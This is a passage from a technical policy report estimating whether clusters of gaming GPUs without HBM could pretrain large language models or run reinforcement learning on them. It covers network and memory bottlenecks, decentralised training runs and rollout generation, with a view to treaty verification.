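| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.17 seconds |

The middle row is the realistic one for gaming cards. Schultheis and Alistarh note that recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other over PCIe, so it all goes through the host computer. In this example, the eight cards would write 600 GB to the host's memory at each step and read 600 GB back. A server with twelve DDR5 modules can move about 614 GB/s, so this would take about 2 seconds. It would take 3 seconds if the software reached only two-thirds of that speed, which is quite possible. Schultheis and Alistarh found that Nvidia's standard communication library used the PCIe links poorly, so they wrote their own routines.

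Most of this waiting is hard to avoid, because the next multiplication uses the summed results. But the share of time added by traffic is closer to that of data-centre GPUs than the difference in link speeds suggests. Sixty-four H100s would finish the arithmetic in 1.1 seconds, so their 0.17 seconds of traffic would add 15%. On the 5090s, traffic would add 23% at PCIe's peak speed and 38% if it went through the host's memory. The gap is this small because the 5090 does arithmetic more slowly, so it needs less network bandwidth to keep up, just as it needs less memory bandwidth.

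Pipeline traffic is far smaller. In each step, a server passes 1.07 GB of results to the next server and receives the same amount of gradients back. A server in the middle of the pipeline also sends gradients to the server before it, so it sends 2.1 GB per step, an average of less than 4 gigabits per second. That is well below the link speed in the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster, though the servers would still count as a cluster under the definition's other tests.

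### Longer pipelines and idle time

The developer can cut the tensor traffic by splitting each matrix over fewer cards and making the pipeline longer, but a longer pipeline leaves servers idle for more of each step. The last server can't start until the first results have passed through all the others, and the servers that finish early have to wait at the end of the step. Developers shorten the wait by dividing the batch into microbatches and sending them through one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the time the cards spend working. For eight stages and 32 microbatches of 2,048 tokens, that is 7/32, or 22%.

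The next table compares three layouts of the same model, with all tensor traffic going through the host's memory. Overhead is the time spent waiting on the network or idle, relative to the time spent on arithmetic. The last column uses a batch 16 times larger, which makes 512 microbatches.

| Layout | Tensor traffic per card, 65,536 tokens | Memory needed on the fullest card | Overhead, 65,536 tokens | Overhead, 1 million tokens |
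|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tensor × 8 pipeline (64 cards) | 75 GB | 23 GB | 68% | 40% |
| 4 tensor × 16 pipeline (64 cards) | 32 GB | 29 GB | 71% | 20% |
| 2 tensor × 40 pipeline (80 cards) | 9 GB | 37 GB | 134% | 13% |

The long pipelines lose more time to idling than they save on the network when the batch is small. A large batch nearly eliminates the idle time, so they then save much more time than they lose.

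But the longest pipeline doesn't fit on 32 GB cards. The first stage must keep its activations for each microbatch until that microbatch has gone through the whole pipeline and back, and a longer pipeline has more microbatches in progress at once. The first stage therefore holds as much as the whole model's activations for one microbatch, about 46 GB, however long the pipeline is. Only tensor parallelism divides this amount further. With two-way tensor parallelism, the first card needs 23 GB for activations and 14 GB for its training state, or 37 GB in total, so it would have to recompute some activations. Small memory therefore forces a developer to use more tensor parallelism, the method that needs the fastest network.

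### Why larger clusters have more trouble

The best layouts in the table need about a million tokens per step for each copy of the model. A developer who wants to finish sooner adds more copies, but each one increases the total batch, which can't grow without limit.

A gradient computed from one batch is a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise, so the developer can make larger updates and needs fewer of them. Beyond the critical batch size, the noise is already so small that extra tokens hardly reduce the number of steps, and the computing power spent on them is mostly wasted. According to Epoch AI, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2018 that the critical batch size rises as a model improves, and a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues put it at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens in total.

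A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model. The formula then gives a critical batch size of about 9 million tokens. At a million tokens per copy, that batch could be split among nine copies of the model. With the 4 × 16 layout, these would use 576 cards and finish the run in about 170 days. At 65,536 tokens per copy, the same batch could be split among 138 copies on about 8,800 cards, which would finish in about 15 days, even with 68% overhead. Both estimates leave out the time to exchange gradients between copies. The run takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half the limit in the MIRI draft. At that scale, a slow network makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

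A frontier run would be harder to split across these cards. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of xAI's Grok 4, would take about 690,000 RTX 5090s or 146,000 H100s to finish in 100 days at 40% utilisation. By the same rules, the model would have 2 trillion parameters and a critical batch size of 44 million tokens. Each 5090 would get 64 tokens per step, compared with about 300 for each H100 and at least 1,024 for each card in the worked example. So the developer would have to divide each copy of the model much more finely, using nearly five times as many chips as with H100s and slower links between them.

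Batches can be larger than the formula suggests. DeepSeek-V3's developers used batches of 63 million tokens, more than twice what the formula gives for the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens. But even a batch several times larger would leave each 5090 with only a few hundred tokens.

Data-centre GPUs will eventually run into the same problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modelled how large a three-month run could get before moving data took too much time. On their main assumptions, utilisation starts to fall significantly beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP. Using the larger batch sizes of Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI puts this point at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Gaming cards would reach the limit in smaller runs because their links are slower.

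Latency, the delay before a message arrives, sets a separate limit. Larger models need more training steps, so each step must be shorter to finish in a fixed time, and eventually a step is too short for the messages between layers. With a delay of 9 microseconds, Epoch AI puts this limit at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run. The limit falls with the square of the delay, so cards with ten times the delay would reach it at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is still hundreds of times the compute used to train Grok 4, so latency would not stop a cluster of gaming cards from training a model on Grok 4's scale.

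### Training with little communication

Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train if copies of the model exchanged full gradients at 60 megabits per second after every step.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange. A second optimiser applies the average, with momentum from earlier rounds, and every group continues from the new weights. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, according to Epoch AI. Later versions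 exchange one part of the model at a time while training continues, and send each number in as few as four bits.

These savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites results from 2025 in which training with eight groups instead of one took 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same result. Extrapolating naively to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six. But copies in the same building can form a single group, because they can still exchange gradients at every step. A developer with a handful of large sites would therefore need close to 1.5 times the compute.

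More recent results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight groups of chips, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with ordinary training. This may not contradict the earlier finding, since a 1.5-fold change in compute often moves benchmark averages only slightly. The groups also don't wait for each other, so one failed chip stops only its own group. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. That would help a developer who replaced each H100 with five gaming cards, since more parts could fail. But the largest model had only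 9 billion parameters, and all the chips were Google's accelerators, which use HBM.

### The largest public runs

Several companies have pretrained models on chips in different places, connected over the internet. The compute column in this table is calculated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
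| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 160 B200s | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 82% |

The strongest evidence is *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a run with about 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Like the model in the worked example, theirs has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed 146-fold. The paper gives speed limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These limits probably apply to each GPU, because downloading about 2 GB from each of the other participants in 70 seconds takes around 4 gigabits per second, about eight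 times the stated download limit. A 4-gigabit connection is ordinary for a small data centre, though fast for a home.

The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6. Meta trained its model in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison can't isolate how distributed training affected performance, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the training data differed. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have happily used such a model in 2023 or 2024, but called it "a bit old fashioned" for 2026. Still, the run used nearly half the compute that the MIRI draft would allow, and almost 50 times the level at which monitoring would begin.

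The method doesn't solve the problem of small memory, because every participant has to hold the whole model. The participant with the least memory therefore limits the model's size, as Cruz points out in *Orion-100B*. Eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of HBM in total, which is already above the MIRI draft's memory limit for undeclared clusters. A participant with RTX 5090s would need about 45 cards to match that 1.4 TB, and the cards would have to exchange data with each other at every layer.

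For Orion-100B, the company Macrocosmos instead divided the model into a pipeline of 16 stages. Each stage fit on a single A100, and three GPUs were assigned to each stage. The GPUs were in five American data centres, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second. To make this work, the developers changed the model to cut the data sent between stages by a factor of 64, from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB at a time. Cruz reports an average utilisation of 30.8% during training, about 65% of the speed of the same GPUs in one place. This approach is the most relevant for small-memory chips because no participant has to hold more than a few layers. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, having used only 0.05% of the tokens a model of this size would normally need, so it remains unclear whether such strong compression would harm a model over a full run.

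Other claims are harder to assess. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025 and was retraining it in public. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, describes a June 2026 run in which the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of different GPUs, including gaming cards. This run would be the closest precedent for large-scale training without HBM, but the model was small and some of the GPUs were high-end.

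At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI concluded that a frontier-scale run over the internet was probably feasible, but that the small companies and volunteers behind these projects were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

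That conclusion is little help to a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could buy or make the chips itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates volunteer projects from large companies that link several of their own data centres. A secret government programme would be more like those companies, and could also lease private fibre between its sites. Nvidia reports that it trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Low-communication training would let such a government hide its chips in many small buildings, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns against exempting sites with only a few thousand chips.

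### Is the network or the memory the harder obstacle?

The network is the harder obstacle for a developer with gaming cards, because the cards lack a fast way to share a model that doesn't fit on any one of them. Low-communication methods help least here because they mostly reduce traffic between copies of the model, while splitting the model across small-memory cards creates traffic within each copy.

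A developer who could design a new chip would have more options. Fast links don't require HBM. They are circuits on the processor die that need space along its edge, and leaving out HBM stacks frees some of that space. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor avoids many of these links. A designer could also attach more LPDDR to each chip, so fewer chips would have to share a model.

Controls on HBM therefore most constrain developers who have to use gaming cards. They would be less effective against a state that could order its own processors from an advanced logic plant, because the same plant could also make the network chips.

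## What changes when training includes reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning depends much more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does, because the model spends most of this stage generating text one token at a time. This slows chips that pair a fast processor with slow memory the most, such as a data-centre chip that used LPDDR. Gaming cards are slowed less, and they compare with an H100 at least as well in generating text as in pretraining. SRAM chips generate text very quickly but can only hold a few texts at once. Developers can generate text and update the weights on separate machines, so they could use a different kind of chip for each.

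### How a model learns from its own output

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs, usually several times each. Each attempt is called a rollout, and a program or another model scores it. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. Pretraining uses data that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the developer has to keep generating new rollouts because the model keeps changing (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). Some rollouts have no effect on the weights. In GRPO, a common method that compares attempts at the same task, this happens when all the attempts at a task get the same score.

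Rollouts are long because current models reason at length before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens on average and up to about 32,000.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

Until recently, reinforcement learning used almost none of the compute in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for everything after pretraining and its extension to longer texts, out of 2.788 million in total, or less than 0.2%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" since then, from scaling up pretraining to training existing models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

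In the best-documented case, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, reinforcement learning was still a modest part of training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the model's final post-training took 96,561 GPU-hours, compared with 1,120,912 for the base model it started from. Post-training was therefore about 8% of the total, and most of it went to reinforcement learning.

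Some companies claim much larger shares. Cursor, a coding-software company, wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training its model took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor put the share at 85% for a later model, Composer 2.5, but that figure also includes other kinds of additional training. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. TBPN Digest's news summary *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) says Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining, though this is weak evidence. The share at the frontier is therefore uncertain, but it could well be half.

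### How much of that time goes to generation?

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's outputs takes most of the training time in nearly every measurement. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In their own tests it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. Generation can still take most of the time when more chips are assigned to it. *PEARL* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks with four times as many GPUs for generation as for updating the weights, and generation accounted for 81.8% of the running time.

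For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, 20 servers generated rollouts and 8 updated the weights. The GPUs in those 8 were idle about 75% of the time. The *Olmo 3* report puts GPU use for generation at about five times that for updates, although its server counts and idle time suggest ten times. Morrison and colleagues found that generation took 87% of the energy used in the reasoning model's own post-training.

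Generation takes a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates, while training on a token takes 6. If the model trains on each generated token once, generation is a quarter of the total FLOP. It takes most of the time because the chips do this arithmetic slowly. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of FLOP takes twice as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A treaty limit in FLOP, like the one in the MIRI draft, therefore allows a developer to use more chip-time if more of the run is reinforcement learning.

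### The key-value cache

During decode, a chip has to read the weights and a record of earlier tokens called the key-value cache. The cache holds the numbers that attention computed for each of those tokens, so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again. Each rollout in a batch needs its own cache. *SortedRL* (2026) names limited HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on generation speed, because the chip has to load weights and caches repeatedly.

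Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. For each token, each layer stores 1,024 numbers called keys and 1,024 called values in a cache. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A rollout that has reached 10,000 tokens has a cache of 3.3 GB. The model's weights, also stored at two bytes per number, take 140 GB.

If the chips work on 16 rollouts of this length at once, they read 140 GB of weights and 52 GB of caches to generate one token for each rollout, or 12 GB per token. The next table gives the highest speeds that memory bandwidth would allow on eight H100s and eight RTX 5090s, if a tenth of the memory is set aside for other uses.

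| | Eight H100s (HBM) | Eight RTX 5090s (GDDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 256 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 26.8 TB/s | 14.3 TB/s |
| Speed with 16 rollouts | 2,200 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| Most rollouts that fit, 16-bit weights | 133 | 27 |
| Speed with that many | 6,200 tokens/s | 1,700 tokens/s |
| Most rollouts that fit, 8-bit weights | 154 | 48 |
| Speed with that many | 7,200 tokens/s | 3,000 tokens/s |

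With equal batches, the H100s are 1.9 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths. With the largest batches that fit, their lead grows to 3.7 times because they have room for more rollouts, and 8-bit weights cut it to 2.4 times. All of these are smaller than the H100's 4.7-fold lead in arithmetic speed, which matters most in pretraining. Similarly, the newer Rubin has 19 times the arithmetic speed of a 5090 but only 11 times the bandwidth.

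The slow links between gaming cards cancel much of this advantage. When eight chips split every layer, they must add up partial results twice per layer, or 160 times per generation step. For 27 rollouts on the 5090s, these transfers would take about 3 milliseconds, on top of the 16 milliseconds spent reading memory. If each exchange also took 20 microseconds to start, that would add another 3 milliseconds and reduce the speed to about 1,200 tokens per second. With NVLink and half the starting delay, the H100s would lose only about 12% of their speed. Their lead would then be about 4.5 times with 16-bit weights and 3.2 times with 8-bit weights.

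Real systems also fall short of these limits. In the four-H100 test by Adiletta and colleagues, decode used only 32% of peak memory bandwidth. In separate tests, a chip reached full bandwidth only when reading more than about 1 GB at once, far more than a typical weight matrix. Splitting a model over more chips makes the pieces each chip reads even smaller, which is another disadvantage for chips with little memory.

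Rollout generation can probably do better than that test because no user is waiting for an answer, so the developer can use larger batches. Morrison and colleagues estimate that their H100s each drew about 600 watts while generating rollouts, or about 86% of the chip's 700-watt limit, compared with 34% in that test.

### Generating and updating on different machines

The machines that generate rollouts need only the weights and room for the caches, so they hold two bytes per parameter instead of sixteen. They also only have to send finished rollouts to the training machines and occasionally receive new weights, rather than exchange data with them at every layer.

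In a synchronous system, the two stages alternate, and the trainer waits for the slowest rollout in each batch. Asynchronous systems run both stages at once. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), separate groups of GPUs generate rollouts and train the model. The trainer uses whichever rollouts are finished, and the generating machines pause only to install new weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that used Miles, with 16 GPUs generating rollouts and 8 updating the weights. The generating machines received new weights after every update.

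This can hurt learning because the model that generated a rollout may be several versions old by the time the trainer uses it, and very old rollouts can push the weights in the wrong direction. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to let the generating model lag at most K versions behind the one in training.

Generating rollouts and updating weights on different chips can also distort the update, because two programs or processors may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may send the token to different experts. The Instella developers recorded which experts each token went through during generation, made the trainer use the same ones, and corrected for the remaining differences. A developer who generated rollouts on SRAM chips and updated the weights on gaming cards would need similar corrections.

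The connection between the two groups can be quite slow. A 32-billion-parameter model has 64 GB of 16-bit weights, which take 51 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. That is short compared with the 15 to 20 minutes that *SortedRL* gives for one round of generation with a model of this size. *RLBoost* (2025) also describes weight transfer as a small fraction of each step, and suggests sending only compressed changes in the weights when the machines are in different data centres. A rollout of 10,000 tokens, including their probabilities, takes up less than 0.1 MB. RLBoost can use a mix of hardware, because each generating machine works independently. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) is designed to divide the stages among different types of GPU.

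Not every developer runs generation and training on separate chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes asynchronous generation for nearly all reinforcement learning tasks, but the two stages take turns on the same chips. This avoids having to decide in advance how many chips each stage needs.

A developer cheating on a treaty might not need to hide the chips that generate rollouts, because they can be separate from the chips used for training. Morrison and colleagues call rollout generation "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". A company with a large declared inference service could generate rollouts there and send them to a much smaller hidden cluster for training. Inspectors would have to check what the service was generating and where it got its weights, as well as how many chips it had.

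### Which chips gain and which lose?

Adding reinforcement learning slows training most on processors with fast arithmetic and slow memory. For example, a designer might build a chip that matches the H100's arithmetic speed but uses sixteen 16 GB packages of LPDDR5X, for a total of 256 GB of memory at just under 1 TB/s. Eight of these chips could hold 519 of the Llama rollouts at once, nearly four times as many as eight H100s. But they would generate only about 2,200 tokens per second, roughly a third as many as the H100s.

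Larger batches help less and less because all the rollouts in a batch share each read of the weights, but each rollout's cache has to be read separately. For 10,000-token Llama rollouts, the arithmetic intensity can't exceed about 50 FLOP per byte at any batch size, well below even the 5090's ridge point of 117. Larger batches also make each rollout slower. With 519 rollouts, the LPDDR chips would take 40 minutes to write 10,000 tokens, so the trainer would have to train on older rollouts. With 133, they would finish in about 12 minutes and generate only about a fifth fewer total tokens per second.

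Slower generation would lengthen a whole training run significantly but not prohibitively. Suppose a run on H100s spends half its chip-time on pretraining and half on reinforcement learning, and generation takes 80% of the reinforcement learning time. The same number of LPDDR chips would take about 75% longer to complete the run, even if they matched the H100s at everything except generation.

A more compact cache would help every chip, especially those with little memory. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to about 70 KB per token, roughly a fifth of Llama's, even though it has nearly ten times as many parameters. But each of its experts processes only one token in 32, so the model needs much larger batches to make good use of each weight it reads.

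Chips that rely on SRAM are fast but hold little data, the opposite of LPDDR chips. In the published speeds that Adiletta and colleagues collected for Llama 3 70B, Groq and Cerebras systems generate more than ten times as many tokens per second as an Nvidia H200 system. But the cache of a single 10,000-token rollout would fill 14 first-generation Groq chips, and a Cerebras processor could hold only 13 such caches even if it stored nothing else. Reinforcement learning depends more on the number of rollouts than on the speed of each one, so SRAM's speed matters less here than in a chatbot. A developer might do best to use these chips only for the longest rollouts, which delay the rest of a batch.

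Adiletta and colleagues propose a different solution, the RPU, a processor designed for decode. It does about 32 operations per byte of memory bandwidth, roughly a tenth of the H100's ratio. In simulations, it ran Llama 3 405B with up to 45 times less delay than H100s using the same power. It isn't HBM-free, because it still uses stacked DRAM beside the processor. But in one of their preferred versions, each stack holds only 768 MB and provides 256 GB/s. A cluster of these chips could have eight times the bandwidth of sixteen H100s and still stay below both of the MIRI draft's limits, neither of which counts bandwidth.

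## Can gaming and workstation graphics cards train large models?

Gaming cards can train language models at close to the speed their processors allow, at least in clusters of up to about a hundred cards. In 2026, a university group pretrained a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s with about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. Other researchers have timed the training of models with up to 34 billion parameters on RTX 4090s, but did not train them to completion. A frontier run takes about 30,000 times as much compute as the 2-billion-parameter model did, so training at that scale remains untested on gaming cards.

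### A complete run on RTX 5090s

In *Puro-2B* (2026), Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University describe pretraining a model of about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. They started with three servers, each holding eight RTX 5090s, and later used twelve. A 400-gigabit network connected the servers.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
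| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Speed per card | 238 TFLOP/s | 192 TFLOP/s |
| Compute | 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP |

The compute row shows the number of cards multiplied by their speed and the training time. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives nearly the same total, 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

In the 24-card phase, each 5090 reached 238 TFLOP/s, which is more than its 16-bit peak of 210 TFLOP/s. This was possible because the group did 72% of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the card processes twice as fast. They calculate a peak of 327 TFLOP/s for that mixture and so report 73% utilisation. On 96 cards the same calculation gives 59%, because exchanging gradients took up more of each step.

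In matched tests on smaller runs, training with 8-bit numbers was 1.36 times as fast and increased the model's prediction error only as much as losing 2% of the compute would. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the finished model scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and nearly as high as its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The run took 22,514 card-hours, which Luo and colleagues value at $6,900, or $0.31 per card-hour. These figures exclude failed runs, preliminary experiments and data preparation. At this price, the 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H200 at $4.00 an hour. But the $0.31 covers only the group's own hardware and electricity, spread over five years, while the $4.00 is a public rental price that also has to cover the owner's profit and idle time. Over five years, $0.31 an hour adds up to about $13,600 per card. An H200 would match the 5090's peak arithmetic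 per dollar if it cost $64,000 over the same period, including electricity and its share of a server. Schultheis and Alistarh list the similar H100 at $30,000, so a buyer who can get data-centre GPUs at ordinary prices might find them just as cheap or cheaper. The Tsinghua group couldn't get Nvidia's newest ones, partly for policy reasons.

The run also avoided the main difficulty of small memory because its model was small. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state would take 32 GB, as much as one card holds. The group split the model into a pipeline of two stages, later four, and didn't use tensor parallelism.

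### Larger models on RTX 4090s

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports timing tests of larger models on 64 RTX 4090s, each with 24 GB of memory. The program addresses the problem in the 70-billion-parameter example, where long pipelines were impractical because the first card had to store too many activations. MEPipe cuts each training text into slices and sends them through the pipeline one after another. It schedules the backward pass early, so cards can discard activations sooner. Peak activation memory falls by more than 70% with four slices per text and by more than 80% with eight. Slicing adds no traffic between cards, because attention uses only earlier tokens, whose keys and values are already on the card.

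A training step for a 13-billion-parameter model took 5.85 seconds on the 64 gaming cards and 6.13 seconds on 32 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2020. For a 34-billion-parameter model, the times were 17.0 and 16.2 seconds. Sun and colleagues price a server with eight 4090s at $30,000 and one with eight A100s at $150,000. At those prices, the 4090 cluster cost $240,000 and the A100 cluster $600,000, which makes the gaming cards about 2.5 times as cost-effective. The gaming cards use more electricity, but at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour the extra power would take about 24 years to cancel out the saving.

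This comparison uses purchase prices on both sides, so it is sounder than the one between the 5090 and the H200, but the A100 is old. The prices Schultheis and Alistarh list suggest a similar advantage over the H100, since a 4090 has a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed at a fifteenth of the price. Those prices cover only the GPU, though, and a developer who buys six times as many cards also needs more servers and network equipment.

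Sun and colleagues report a utilisation of 35% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which understates how efficiently the cards ran. They divide the measured 116 TFLOP/s by 330 TFLOP/s, a peak that the 4090 reaches only when it adds up products in 16 bits. They used 32-bit totals to keep training stable, and the peak in that mode is 165 TFLOP/s, so the actual utilisation was 70%. For the 34-billion-parameter model, it was 61%. Both figures are well above the 40% assumed in the earlier estimates of cluster size. However, each test lasted only 100 steps, so the tests measured speed but not whether a long run would succeed.

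### Why the same cards did badly in 2023

An earlier benchmark had suggested that gaming cards were nearly useless for pretraining. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared servers with eight gaming cards each to a server with eight A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links for the Chinese market. It reported that the A800 server was more than 50 times as fast in every case except when the model's weights had only four bits each.

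Their own measurements show a smaller gap for the 4090. When both servers used the same settings for a 7-billion-parameter model, the A800s were between 4 and 42 times as fast as the 4090s. The ratio reaches 50 only when each server uses its own fastest setting, because some settings didn't fit in the 4090's 24 GB. All these tests gave each card a single text of 350 tokens at a time. With the largest batches that fit, the A800s were only about 8 times as fast for the 7-billion-parameter model, but still 86 times as fast for a 13-billion-parameter one.

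Hardware differences can't explain ratios this large. An A800 does arithmetic only 1.9 times as fast as a 4090. In the test with the 42-fold gap, each 4090 had to fetch about 12 GB of weights twice per step and send about 12 GB of gradients. Its PCIe link could move all this data in a little over a second, but the step took 22 seconds.

The next table shows how much faster the same card became. It gives tokens per second for each card, calculated from the published results. The tests used different batch sizes and text lengths, so small differences mean little.

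| Test | Cards | 7 billion parameters | 13–14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 A800s | 3,490 | 1,860 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 RTX 4090s | 450 | 22 |
| Sun and colleagues | 32 A100s | 5,090 | 2,670 |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 RTX 4090s | 2,580 | 1,400 |
| Schultheis and Alistarh, 16-bit | 4 RTX 4090s | 2,730 | 1,300 |
| Schultheis and Alistarh, mostly 8-bit | 4 RTX 4090s | 4,130 | 1,950 |

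With 16-bit numbers, the 4090 became about six times as fast on the smaller model and about 60 times as fast on the larger one. The A100 improved much less. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the A100 was about twice as fast as a 4090, which roughly matches the ratio of their arithmetic speeds. So in clusters of this size, the gaming card's slower memory and links have little effect on its relative performance when the software is good.

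The biggest change was in what the cards send each other. The 2023 tests mostly relied on sharding or offloading, so every card had to fetch every layer's weights, then used them for only a few hundred tokens. In a pipeline, each card keeps its own weights and sends only the much smaller results for each token. Newer programs also process far more tokens per transfer and compute while the next transfer is under way.

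### How offloading works on gaming cards

According to Yuan and colleagues, offloading the training state to the host's memory does not slow training if moving a layer takes no longer than the arithmetic for the layer next to it. To meet this condition, a 4090 needs about 5,200 tokens per layer, compared with 3,300 for a 5090, because the 4090's PCIe link is half as fast. A card with slower arithmetic needs fewer tokens. Schultheis and Alistarh found that the RTX 5060 Ti, which has a third of the 4090's arithmetic speed but the same PCIe bandwidth, reached 70% utilisation on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 61% for the 4090.

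The less memory a card has, the more data the LLMQ program moves off it. The optimiser's averages go first, then the master copy of the weights, the saved activations and finally the gradients. Each stage frees room for a larger batch, which gives the card more arithmetic to do during the next transfer. Gaming cards were slow at reading the host's memory directly, so the program copies data into two small buffers on the card, filling one while the card works from the other. Direct reading worked better on the L40S, a server card.

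Schultheis and Alistarh wrote their own routines to replace Nvidia's communication library, which runs transfers on the same GPU cores that do the arithmetic. Their routines use copy engines, separate circuits on the GPU that only move data, so the cores stay free to calculate.

Copy engines can collect a layer's weights from several cards without help, but they can't add up gradients. LLMQ therefore splits that job into three steps:

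1. Each card adds its own part of the gradient to a running total, which frees the memory that this part occupied.
2. The copy engines fill the free space with gradients from the other cards, while the cores work on the next layer.
3. The cores add the gradients that have arrived to the total.

On four 4090s, this raised the speed for a 14-billion-parameter model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. On four L40S cards, which can send data to each other directly, the gain was only about 4%. LLMQ also keeps a copy of the weights in the host's memory. This adds no traffic, because data passing between gaming cards has to go through the host's memory anyway.

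Offloading lets a large model fit on a few cards, but training it takes a long time. LLMQ processes 1,400 tokens per second when it trains a 7-billion-parameter model on one 16 GB card. Training on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than three years at that speed. A 32-billion-parameter model on four 4090s trains at 3,400 tokens per second with 51% utilisation, and would take six years at the same ratio. The longest pretraining run Schultheis and Alistarh show trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

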